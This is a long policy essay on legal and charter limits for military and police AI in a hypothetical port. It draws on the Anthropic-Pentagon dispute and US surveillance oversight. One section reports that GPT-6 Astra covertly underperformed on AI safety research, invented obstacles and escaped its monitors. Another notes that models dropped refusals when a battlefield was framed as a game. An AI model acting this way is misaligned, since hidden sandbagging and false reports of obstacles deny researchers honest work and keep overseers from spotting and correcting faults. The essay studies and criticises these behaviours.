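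The proposal is firm only that AI systems should refuse to break core laws, such as the constitution, the main criminal laws and the basic duties not to injure people. Refusing to murder matters far more than refusing to jaywalk, and an agent that stopped work over every minor regulation would be useless. Some dangerous acts may be legal. Forethought gives the example of inserting a hidden loyalty into an AI system, which a charter would have to forbid separately.

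An AI agent could interpret the law itself, but it might reach a conclusion no lawyer shares and then act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, provided it ignores improper influences, such as the possibility that someone could bribe the judge or that the president would issue a pardon. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind a government, so the agent may have little to base its prediction on.

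Having AI predict judges' rulings also gives judges a great deal of power. If a single judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government agent overnight, whoever controlled that judge would control the government. O'Keefe's group suggests sending such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges. Forethought worries that even a supreme court could stage a coup if machines deferred to it completely, whereas soldiers today would ignore judges who claimed to run the country. It would rather have AI predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, though it admits this is hard to define.

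O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risks, since people do so every day and the law is often unclear. For a constitutional crisis, they cite a suggestion from the forecast *AI 2027* that military AI could stay out of it and leave the matter to human soldiers. That would have been the right default in Seoul. Yoon could declare martial law in some circumstances, and an agent might have needed hours to work out whether they applied. But South Korea's constitution doesn't let martial law suspend parliament, so the order to drag members out was much easier to judge. An agent that refused that order and took no part in enforcing martial law would have left the chamber open.

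### What refusals cost

One objection is that a machine able to refuse orders holds a veto over elected leaders. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require agents that would sometimes reject those interpretations. They answer the broader objection by arguing that laws in a republic come from elected representatives and have more legitimacy than an AI company's values. Soldiers may already refuse manifestly unlawful orders and are not generally seen as holding a veto.

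This reply has merit, but an unelected supplier determines, through training, what the machine treats as unlawful. The port can limit this problem by letting the machine refuse to act but do nothing more. The machine could then refuse to clear a square, which leaves the leader free to ask the police, but it could not lock the leader out of the building, because that would be a form of governing.

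Mistaken refusals in battle are a more practical danger. Suppose a commander gives 1,000 lawful orders for every unlawful one, and the software recognises every unlawful order but also refuses 1 percent of the lawful ones. It will refuse eleven orders, ten of them by mistake. Some of those mistakes could get people killed, for example if the interceptors stayed on the ground while drones dived at the fuel depot. Better software would help, but the port can do more by deciding when its agents should refuse. They should never refuse to stop an attacking uncrewed drone because of legal doubts, and should always refuse to use weapons on a crowd. Cases between these two already need approval from three key-holders, so people decide them.

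The last problem is that a law-following machine will also follow a bad law. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires people to do things they consider wrong, so they don't want the law to be the only constraint. The port's ban on using armed drones against residents therefore belongs in its constitution, which a council majority can't change. Leaving force against people to human officers also helps, since they can refuse a cruel order even if a lawyer has approved it.

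All of this depends on the training, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that present methods give no strong guarantee that advanced agents will obey any particular set of rules. The port should therefore treat the AI's refusal as an additional barrier and keep the height limit, the locks and the cap on each officer's command, which work even if the AI does not refuse.

### Why a refusal has to be open

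In November 2026 OpenAI published an example of a model secretly withholding its help. Its staff first noticed the problem on 20 August, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. When GPT-6 Astra worked on AI safety research, it sometimes abandoned solutions that worked or reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

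OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16 percent in the capability version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The gap barely shrank, to 4.7 percentage points, when the researchers left out open refusals and the runs in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when they also left out every run in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Zvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's monitoring had not flagged the behaviour. OpenAI found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research and thinks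 excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

Anyone might reasonably hesitate over some of these tasks, such as training a model to evade monitors. OpenAI's position is that a model may refuse such work but has to say so. Openness matters even more with weapons. If an interceptor deliberately flew too slowly instead of openly refusing an order, its officer would blame a weak battery or a strong headwind and keep relying on it. The same behavior could spare a crowd one night and let drones reach the depot the next, and engineers could not correct it because they would not know about it.

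The soldiers who ate noodles near Seoul were also withholding their help without saying so, and most people are glad they did. But each of them delayed only a small part of one operation, and a court could later ask them why. By contrast, a fault in a shared model affects every machine at once. People also hide refusals because they fear punishment, but that doesn't justify a machine hiding its own.

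Open refusal has a drawback because it shows a would-be dictator which software to replace. But the port's interceptors load only versions the reviewers have signed, so a leader could not swap in a more obedient model overnight. The refusal should also reach people outside the chain of command at the same time as it reaches the leader. Forethought recommends that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

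According to IT之家, OpenAI found that an automated grader used in training sometimes scored covert withholding higher than either openly refusing a task or fully completing it, though OpenAI could not show that this caused the problem. The port's reviewers should give the agents unlawful orders in realistic exercises and fail any version that pretends to comply.

### Keeping soldiers out of police work

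Many countries limit what their armed forces may do at home. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The biggest exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops when a state asks for help. The president can also send them without a request if unrest makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts or deprives people of their constitutional rights. President Eisenhower used this power in 1957 to protect nine Black students entering a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, after the governor had used state troops to keep them out. President George H. W. Bush used it during the 1992 Los Angeles riots.

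Little Rock is an example of why a national government might need the power to use troops at home. But the Insurrection Act lets the president decide whether the conditions for using them exist, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess that decision since a Supreme Court ruling in 1827. The president must first order the crowd to disperse, but needs no vote in Congress and faces no deadline. Germany and South Korea give their legislatures more control. Germany's armed forces must stop fighting insurgents at home if either chamber of parliament demands it, and South Korea's president must lift martial law if a majority of the legislature votes to end it.

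Courts can enforce the Posse Comitatus Act, but slowly. In June 2025 the Trump administration sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. In September, after most of the troops had left, a federal judge ruled that the administration had broken the act by using them for police work such as crowd control. The government appealed.

Automation widens the gaps in the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the US military for law enforcement. The act doesn't cover police forces or National Guard troops under a governor's command, even if they fly the same drones as the army. Congress also allows the military to lend equipment to the police. Police need a trained crew to use a borrowed helicopter, but software can fly a borrowed swarm of drones. A charter should therefore restrict what the machines do to people, regardless of which office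 owns them.

Forethought tentatively suggests a strict ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. They could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could put down an uprising. The rule's main advantage is its simplicity, since testers can check it and a machine can follow it without interpreting constitutional law. Its weak point is the exception for invaders, because camera footage doesn't show who is a citizen and leaders often describe protesters as foreign agents. The port should drop this exception and ban autonomous weapons from firing on anyone on land. If armed attackers came ashore, police and national troops would then have to fight them without help from armed drones. That is a real drawback, but a small city shouldn't depend on robots to win a street battle.

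### An order to clear the square

One evening the council votes to dismiss the head of the administration, and 3,000 residents gather outside the chamber to make sure the decision holds. The head calls the crowd a security threat and starts giving orders.

| Order | What the port's agents do |
|---|---|
| Clear the square with the interceptors | Refuse, whoever confirms the order |
| List everyone the cameras saw there | Refuse, unless a judge's order names a person |
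| Lock the council chamber "for safety" | Refuse, because councillors could not meet |
| Check whether people are being crushed near the steps | Send an unarmed drone that identifies nobody |
| Stop an attack drone that is heading for the crowd | Intercept it above 50 metres, once two officers have armed the system |

Agents that control access to buildings may matter as much as the drones. In Seoul the struggle was over whether legislators could reach the chamber, and an agent that controls doors, lifts and staff passes could have kept them out without firing a shot. The rule against obstructing the council therefore has to bind every agent in the administration, including those that have nothing to do with weapons.

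If somebody in the crowd starts shooting, human police deal with it under the ordinary rules on force. They might be slower than a drone, and someone could die as a result. But software that can fire into a crowd to stop a gunman can also be triggered by a false report of one, so a leader who controls the reports could make it fire on the crowd.

The port could adopt this clause:

*No armed or remotely operated machine may use or threaten force against people on land. No official, key-holder or emergency order may suspend this rule, and only a referendum may change it. Police officers who are present in person may use force under the general rules for police.*

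*An AI agent must refuse any order that would break this rule or keep the council from meeting. It must say that it is refusing and why, and immediately inform the key-holders, all councillors and the judge on duty. It may take no other action against the person who gave the order. If an agent doubts the legality of any other order to use force, it must tell the key-holders and wait until three of them have confirmed the order in writing. The judge on duty may halt that order. Legal doubt is no reason to delay stopping an uncrewed aircraft that is attacking.*

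*No one may punish an officer for refusing an order that a court later finds unlawful.*

The last sentence is there because the head will call the police next. An officer who has just seen the machines refuse, and knows that every councillor has seen it too, will find it easier to refuse as well.

A cleverer leader would split the order into pieces that each look harmless. The leader might tell one agent to fly 20 interceptors over the square for a training exercise, another to play a recorded warning through the loudspeakers, and a third to switch off the street lights. Each agent could find its own task lawful. The safety agent that watches whole engagements should therefore see orders to every department. The interceptors should also stay above 50 metres, even if nobody has worked out the exercise's real purpose.

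## Deciding what AI suppliers may restrict

The port's agents refuse to clear the square partly because their supplier trained them to refuse. The supplier could also train them to refuse other orders, or forbid some uses in its contract. These limits can protect residents when their leaders would not, but they also give a private company influence over how a public body defends itself. In 2026 Anthropic and the United States government disputed two such limits, first in negotiations and then in court.

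### A contract with two limits

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security customers, in March 2025, and awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users could use Claude in ways ordinary customers could not, such as for offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's usage policy, which customers accept as part of the contract, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

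In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, writing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

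Michael also objected to what he called an "approval role" for Anthropic in military operations. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, this requirement was the weakest part of Anthropic's position, because nobody should have to call a company for permission during a battle.

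### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits or designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might be sabotaged. These threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

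Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

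### The terms OpenAI and xAI accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed in February to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced a deal hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to the excerpts OpenAI published, its contract also allows all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with data bought from brokers.

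The surveillance clause goes further than American law, which leaves agencies fairly free to buy such data. The weapons clause adds much less, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A fully autonomous weapon that had passed the Pentagon's review might therefore not break the contract. OpenAI said the contract preserves the rules in force when it was signed, which would at least keep a later, looser directive from weakening the clause.

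OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud, with its own safety filters, instead of installing them on weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". That seems too harsh, because keeping models in the cloud means a drone cannot use them once it loses its radio link. But the restriction would not stop a cloud model from choosing a target and sending the coordinates to a drone, as the agent in the port's control room could.

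### One ruling for Anthropic and one against

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The case in San Francisco concerned a law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

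Lin also found that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon warned in a four-page justification that the company could disable Claude during a battle, but the government could not show how. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

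Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude as manipulation because it makes Claude refuse certain tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

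Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the surrounding words in the statute do. Otherwise, she said, the government could blacklist any contractor that insists in good faith on terms the government dislikes. National Law Review warns that the ruling could even apply to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

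The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The majority in Washington thought the contract dispute had led to the exclusion, since the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years. Any customer might drop a supplier after rejecting its terms, so this plausibly explains the removal of Claude from military systems. It doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from the civilian business of every military contractor. Lin's finding of retaliation is a much more convincing explanation for that.

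On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling extends a law against hostile foreigners to every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it, since the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In California, the government appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment included a permanent injunction, and nothing further had happened in that case by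 mid-October (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but civilian agencies may still buy it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, and complained that its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record.

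Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose its supplier but may not punish one for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier because of the limits it sets. Neither ruling decided who should set the limits on military AI, or whether a government should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

### No off-switch for the supplier

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the condition of prior approval to disabling and degrading as well.

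The memorandum backs this rule by ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. The order also covers subcontractors, so it applies to companies that sell through a partner, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Agency heads who grant a waiver must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

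The ban on remote control is sensible even for a customer that trusts its supplier, because a hacker who broke into the supplier's systems could use its off-switch. But under the ban, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't stop the system and has to persuade the government to act. A charter that adopts the ban should therefore require suppliers to report faults, and should name an official who must respond.

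This rule would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, because Anthropic had no off-switch for Claude Gov. It is unclear whether a model trained to refuse certain orders "prevents" its own use. If the government knew about the refusals and approved the model anyway, the model should comply with the rule, but an agency could still treat the supplier's insistence on them as violating the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, observes in his joint assessment with Horowitz that the rule settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do.

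### Who should decide

The best argument for letting the government decide is that voters can remove it. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case, argues that officials answerable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier who can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Anthropic's limits may appeal to people who distrust this administration, but another company could just as easily forbid an elected government to defend an ally. An army would also be very hard to command if each of its five suppliers imposed its own foreign policy.

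This argument is weaker when the customer can go elsewhere. A company that declines to sell for some purpose doesn't command anyone, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors. "All lawful uses" is also less neutral than it sounds, because in practice the executive decides what is lawful until a court rules otherwise.

Suppliers have a better claim to judge whether a model is reliable, because they have trained it and watched it fail. A recent test supports Anthropic's caution. The evaluation startup Vals showed AI models satellite pictures of the school in Minab and its surroundings and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model, although the pictures showed a wall separating the school from the neighbouring military compound (International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian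 School as a Military Target*). Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that current frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Since outsiders could also demonstrate the danger, a customer with good testers need not rely on the supplier's word.

Anthropic's two limits therefore deserve different treatment. It objected to autonomous weapons mostly because it considered models too unreliable, a claim that reviewers can test and that may stop being true as models improve. Mass surveillance would remain objectionable even if Claude never made a mistake. The main question there is how much a government should know about its citizens, and a company's engineers have no special authority to answer it.

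Nguyen thinks Congress should write the surveillance ban and the revised weapons rules into law. A statute would bind every supplier and every later administration, so Anthropic would not have to risk its business to defend a limit, and a less scrupulous competitor could not win the contract by dropping that limit. But legislatures are slow, and a majority may prefer not to restrain its own leader. Horowitz adds that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. These are good reasons to let suppliers refuse in the meantime, but they don't justify making companies a permanent substitute for a legislature.

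### Why a model's published rules may not apply to its military version

Anthropic published its written rules for Claude in a constitution in January 2026. In one passage, it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A council that read this might feel safer buying Claude for its drones.

But the constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov is a separate product with a looser usage policy. Its monitoring only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see, whereas the ordinary version has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. The published constitution is therefore not evidence that Claude Gov would refuse to help suppress a protest, though none of this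 proves that it would help.

Suppliers have reasonable grounds for making a separate version. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. A model that won't discuss dangerous germs with a stranger may be useless to an epidemiologist. Military analysts likewise have to ask about weapons, so their version needs fewer refusals. The charter's drafters should find out which refusals the supplier removed, ask for the rules it used to train the delivered version, and have the reviewers test whether the model follows those rules.

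### Where to put a limit

A drafter can put a limit in the contract, the model's training or a statute. Having several suppliers affects how well these limits work, but is not itself a limit.

| Method | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier can sue or stop supplying | The supplier may never learn of a breach, and the customer can end the contract |
| Training | The model refuses, even if nobody is watching | Users trick the model, or it refuses lawful work |
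| Several suppliers | The customer can replace one whose terms it rejects | The customer can also shop for the supplier with the fewest limits |
| Statute | Courts can enforce it against the customer and every supplier | The legislature acts too late, or the executive ignores the law |

The contract in the Anthropic dispute was particularly hard to enforce, because the company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A limit trained into a model doesn't depend on anyone seeing those requests, but refusals were rare in the Vals test, and models that did refuse often complied once the researchers described the battlefield as a game. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an American supplier that trains such refusals into a model also risks exclusion from defence work.

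Competition between suppliers keeps any one of them from coercing a customer, but it also weakens every voluntary limit. Suppose five companies could supply the port and each has an 80 percent chance of insisting on a ban on mass surveillance. If they decide independently, the chance that all five insist is only about 33 percent (0.8⁵). A port that wanted to spy on its residents would have about a 67 percent chance of finding a willing supplier. An important limit should therefore bind the port whichever company it buys from.

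### What the port should choose

The port should put its limits on force and surveillance in its constitution and statutes, and have its suppliers train the models to follow them. The contract should repeat those limits so that nobody can claim to be unaware of them. A supplier that wants stricter limits on lawful uses can decline to sell, but it shouldn't be able to add them once the port depends on its software.

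A different rule should apply to a supplier's warnings about reliability. If a supplier warns that its model confuses fishing crews with armed attackers in fog, the port should not use the model to identify attackers in fog until its reviewers have tested that use and explained in writing why they disagree with the warning. This way, the port takes the supplier's knowledge seriously but still makes the final decision.

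The port should never need a supplier's permission during an attack. If drones were 200 seconds away and the supplier's duty officer took four minutes to answer the phone, the fuel depot would already be on fire when the officer answered.

The supplier must also be able to leave without leaving the city undefended. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The port has far fewer staff to test a replacement, so the port should require a year's notice. Its second supplier of interceptor software would provide some protection in the meantime. The port should have the right to keep running the last version its reviewers approved.

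Some of these terms favour the port heavily, and a supplier may worry about being tied for a year to a government that starts abusing its software. An off-switch would protect the residents in that case, but the company's managers would control it. A judge can serve the same purpose and has a better claim to decide. The port could adopt this clause:

*Only this charter and the council's statutes may restrict the port's lawful use of an AI system in service. Before selling a system, a supplier must disclose the rules it used to train that version, the orders the system will refuse and the uses the supplier considers unsafe. The port may not put a system to a use its supplier has declared unsafe until the reviewers have tested that use and given the council written reasons for allowing it.*

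*No supplier may have the means to disable or alter a system in service without the port's approval, and no use of force may depend on a supplier's permission. A supplier that discovers a fault must report it to the reviewers at once. A supplier that learns of a use that breaks this charter must inform the judge on duty, who may order the port to stop. Such an order may not prevent the port from intercepting uncrewed aircraft that are attacking it.*

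*A supplier may leave on one year's notice. The port may end a supplier's contract, but may not punish it in any other way for refusing terms or criticising the port.*

The last sentence follows from Judge Lin's ruling. Suppliers will report faults and abuses less readily if the port can ruin them for doing so. Even a brave supplier will miss most abuses without access to the port's systems, so the port needs its own inspectors who can see how those systems are used.

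## Checking compliance and keeping the rules in force in an emergency

The port's inspectors have to find out what its agents and weapons did, including things the administration would rather hide. Some secrecy is legitimate, because an attacker who knew the cameras' blind spots would use them to get in. But secrecy also hides abuses from the people who could complain about them. The United States has spent half a century trying to check agencies that work in secret, with mixed results.

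### What the Church Committee found

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had been spying on opponents of the Vietnam War, in violation of its charter. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Senator Frank Church led the inquiry. The committee interviewed some 800 people and reviewed 110,000 documents in 16 months, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. President Gerald Ford had promised to cooperate. The "Family Jewels", an internal CIA report on the agency's own misdeeds, was among the most useful documents.

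The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) counted more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at FBI headquarters alone. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The FBI also tried to ruin people, including Martin Luther King. It sent him a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. At one point the FBI had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a "national emergency".

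Many of these programmes began with a narrow purpose and grew. The FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether it had communist connections, although a report from the first year had found that it tended to avoid them. Government auditors estimated that only 1.3 percent of 17,528 domestic investigations in 1974 ended in a conviction. The committee did accept that informants inside terrorist groups had helped to prevent serious violence.

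Abuses by the FBI and the CIA continued for decades because the victims did not know about them and so could not sue. Supervisors could not rely on what the agencies told them. In 1970 the heads of both agencies told President Nixon in a signed report that the opening of mail had ended, while the CIA was still doing it. The Church Committee got further than earlier overseers because it read the agencies' own files. An institution whose AI agents kept no records could not be investigated that way.

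### The court that Congress built

President Ford wanted the Church Committee to release only a summary, but it published six volumes totaling 2,702 pages, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a secret court to issue warrants for wiretaps in intelligence cases. Both still exist, but President Carter's executive order setting new guidelines for the intelligence agencies lasted only until 1981, when President Reagan replaced it.

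The court usually hears only the government's side. It refused 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, which earned it a reputation as a rubber stamp, but refused 26 in full in 2017 alone, The Washington Times (2018) reported. Refusals are a poor measure of how strict the judges are, because government lawyers can amend or withdraw an application that looks likely to fail. In 2013 the presiding judge told senators that the court had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications it received over three months. The court issued a denial order in February 2025 and did not approve a new certification for surveillance against drug trafficking until April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

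The court has had more trouble with Section 702, a 2008 addition to the act. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, under rules that the judges approve each year. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for a particular American. FBI officials repeatedly broke their own standards in searches related to the Capitol attack of January 2021 and the racial justice protests of 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026).

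### Searches that nobody counted

On 17 March 2026 the court objected to software that let analysts run a broad search and then filter the results to one American's messages. The judges considered this a search of that person. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the filters let analysts do this without the legally required approval, written justification and record. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, points out that searches the agencies did not log were also missing from audits and the annual count.

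Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 percent. That figure may have been accurate for the searches the FBI counted. Suppose an agency logs 1,000 searches and 10 break the rules, so it reports 99 percent compliance. If its staff also ran 500 unlogged searches that all broke the rules, the true figure is 66 percent, and auditing the log would not reveal this.

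The law gave the government 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary. By late October it had done neither. The year before, it had released the February denial order on the last permitted day. Shortly before an expected vote on renewing Section 702, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, could tell his colleagues about "serious abuses" only in general terms and refer them to a classified letter in a secure Senate office (Wyden, 2026).

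So the judges did find the problem, and they ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. But they also authorised another year of collection, and the government faced no visible penalty for missing the publication deadline. The port's charter should specify what happens if a report is late, preferably a consequence that takes effect without the cooperation of the official who missed the deadline.

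### Tools for checking AI

Forethought wants governments to log all their use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not simply delete. Complete logs would show who gave an order, what the agent saw and what it did. Forethought adds that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. This helps, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can withhold its best work without its monitors noticing. Suppliers often can't keep the logs, because government contracts forbid them to retain any data.

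A log fails if someone deletes entries or uses a tool that doesn't write to it. Each entry in the port's log can include the digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that deleting one breaks the chain and can be detected. The city's judges should hold a copy, because an administrator could otherwise rebuild the whole chain to hide a deletion. The interceptors and the camera search can prevent unlogged orders by rejecting any command that lacks a receipt from the log. An attacker who disabled the log would then also disable the defence, so each interceptor needs its own small backup log.

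Nobody can read all these entries. Suppose the port's agents take 2 million logged actions a day and five of them break the charter. An inspector who reads 1,000 entries at random has about a 0.25 percent chance of seeing any of the five. Forethought therefore proposes software that flags suspicious behaviour and automatically reports it to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee. If that software wrongly flags one lawful action in a thousand, it produces about 2,000 false alarms a day, while three inspectors who spend five minutes on each can check 288. The port should have them check flags about weapons and the tracking of named people first. The head of the administration should have no say in what triggers a flag, since raising the threshold far enough would stop the flags even with the software still running.

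Auditors with security clearance can find problems that no single suspicious act would reveal, such as untrained operators or skipped tests. Forethought proposes expanding the ability of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to do this in national security. An administration can defeat auditors by withholding documents or denying them staff. IBTimes UK reported that in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found the FBI's audit office understaffed and about to be absorbed into another division.

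Officials can also refuse to release even basic numbers. The Pentagon did not explicitly tell DefenseScoop why it was silent about reviews of autonomous weapons since 2023. In 2019 it had said there had been none, which gave the number without identifying any weapon. A rival might learn something from a rising number of reviews, but voters would learn much more, so the port should publish how many systems its reviewers approved, refused and exempted each year.

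Some abuses, such as a spoken order or an exercise that everyone in the room knows is fake, leave no record, so only a witness can report them. Forethought wants to let whistleblowers in national security take classified concerns to Congress. The law has often protected them badly. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained internally and to congressional staff about waste and illegal surveillance, and later talked to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010 and dropped them all the next year, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. By then he had lost his career. Automation also reduces the number of witnesses. An operation that once involved 50 people may now involve three, and a leader can choose three loyal ones. The port's rule that agents report unlawful orders to councillors and a judge makes up for some of the missing witnesses.

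Compensation gives victims a reason to come forward and makes abuse expensive for the institution. Their claims can reveal harm that nobody inside noticed, for example when a resident lost a permit because software confused them with somebody else. Compensation doesn't work when victims don't know what happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to. Payment can also come late. The United States interned about 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War, but Congress did not vote to pay the survivors $20,000 each until 1988. The port should have to tell people within 90 days that it searched for them unlawfully, unless a judge agrees to a delay. It should also have to pay them a fixed sum without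 making them prove how the search harmed them.

### How limits disappear

All this checking is useless if the rule itself has gone. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, known as NSM-25, on the use of AI in national security. The accompanying Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI to:

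- track people solely because they exercised rights such as free speech;
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained staff in charge of the estimate;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- remove a human from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

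The framework also required a yearly inventory of high-impact AI and a way for staff to complain anonymously. An agency could waive the minimum safeguards for up to a year at a time, but had to report each waiver within three days and publish the total each year.

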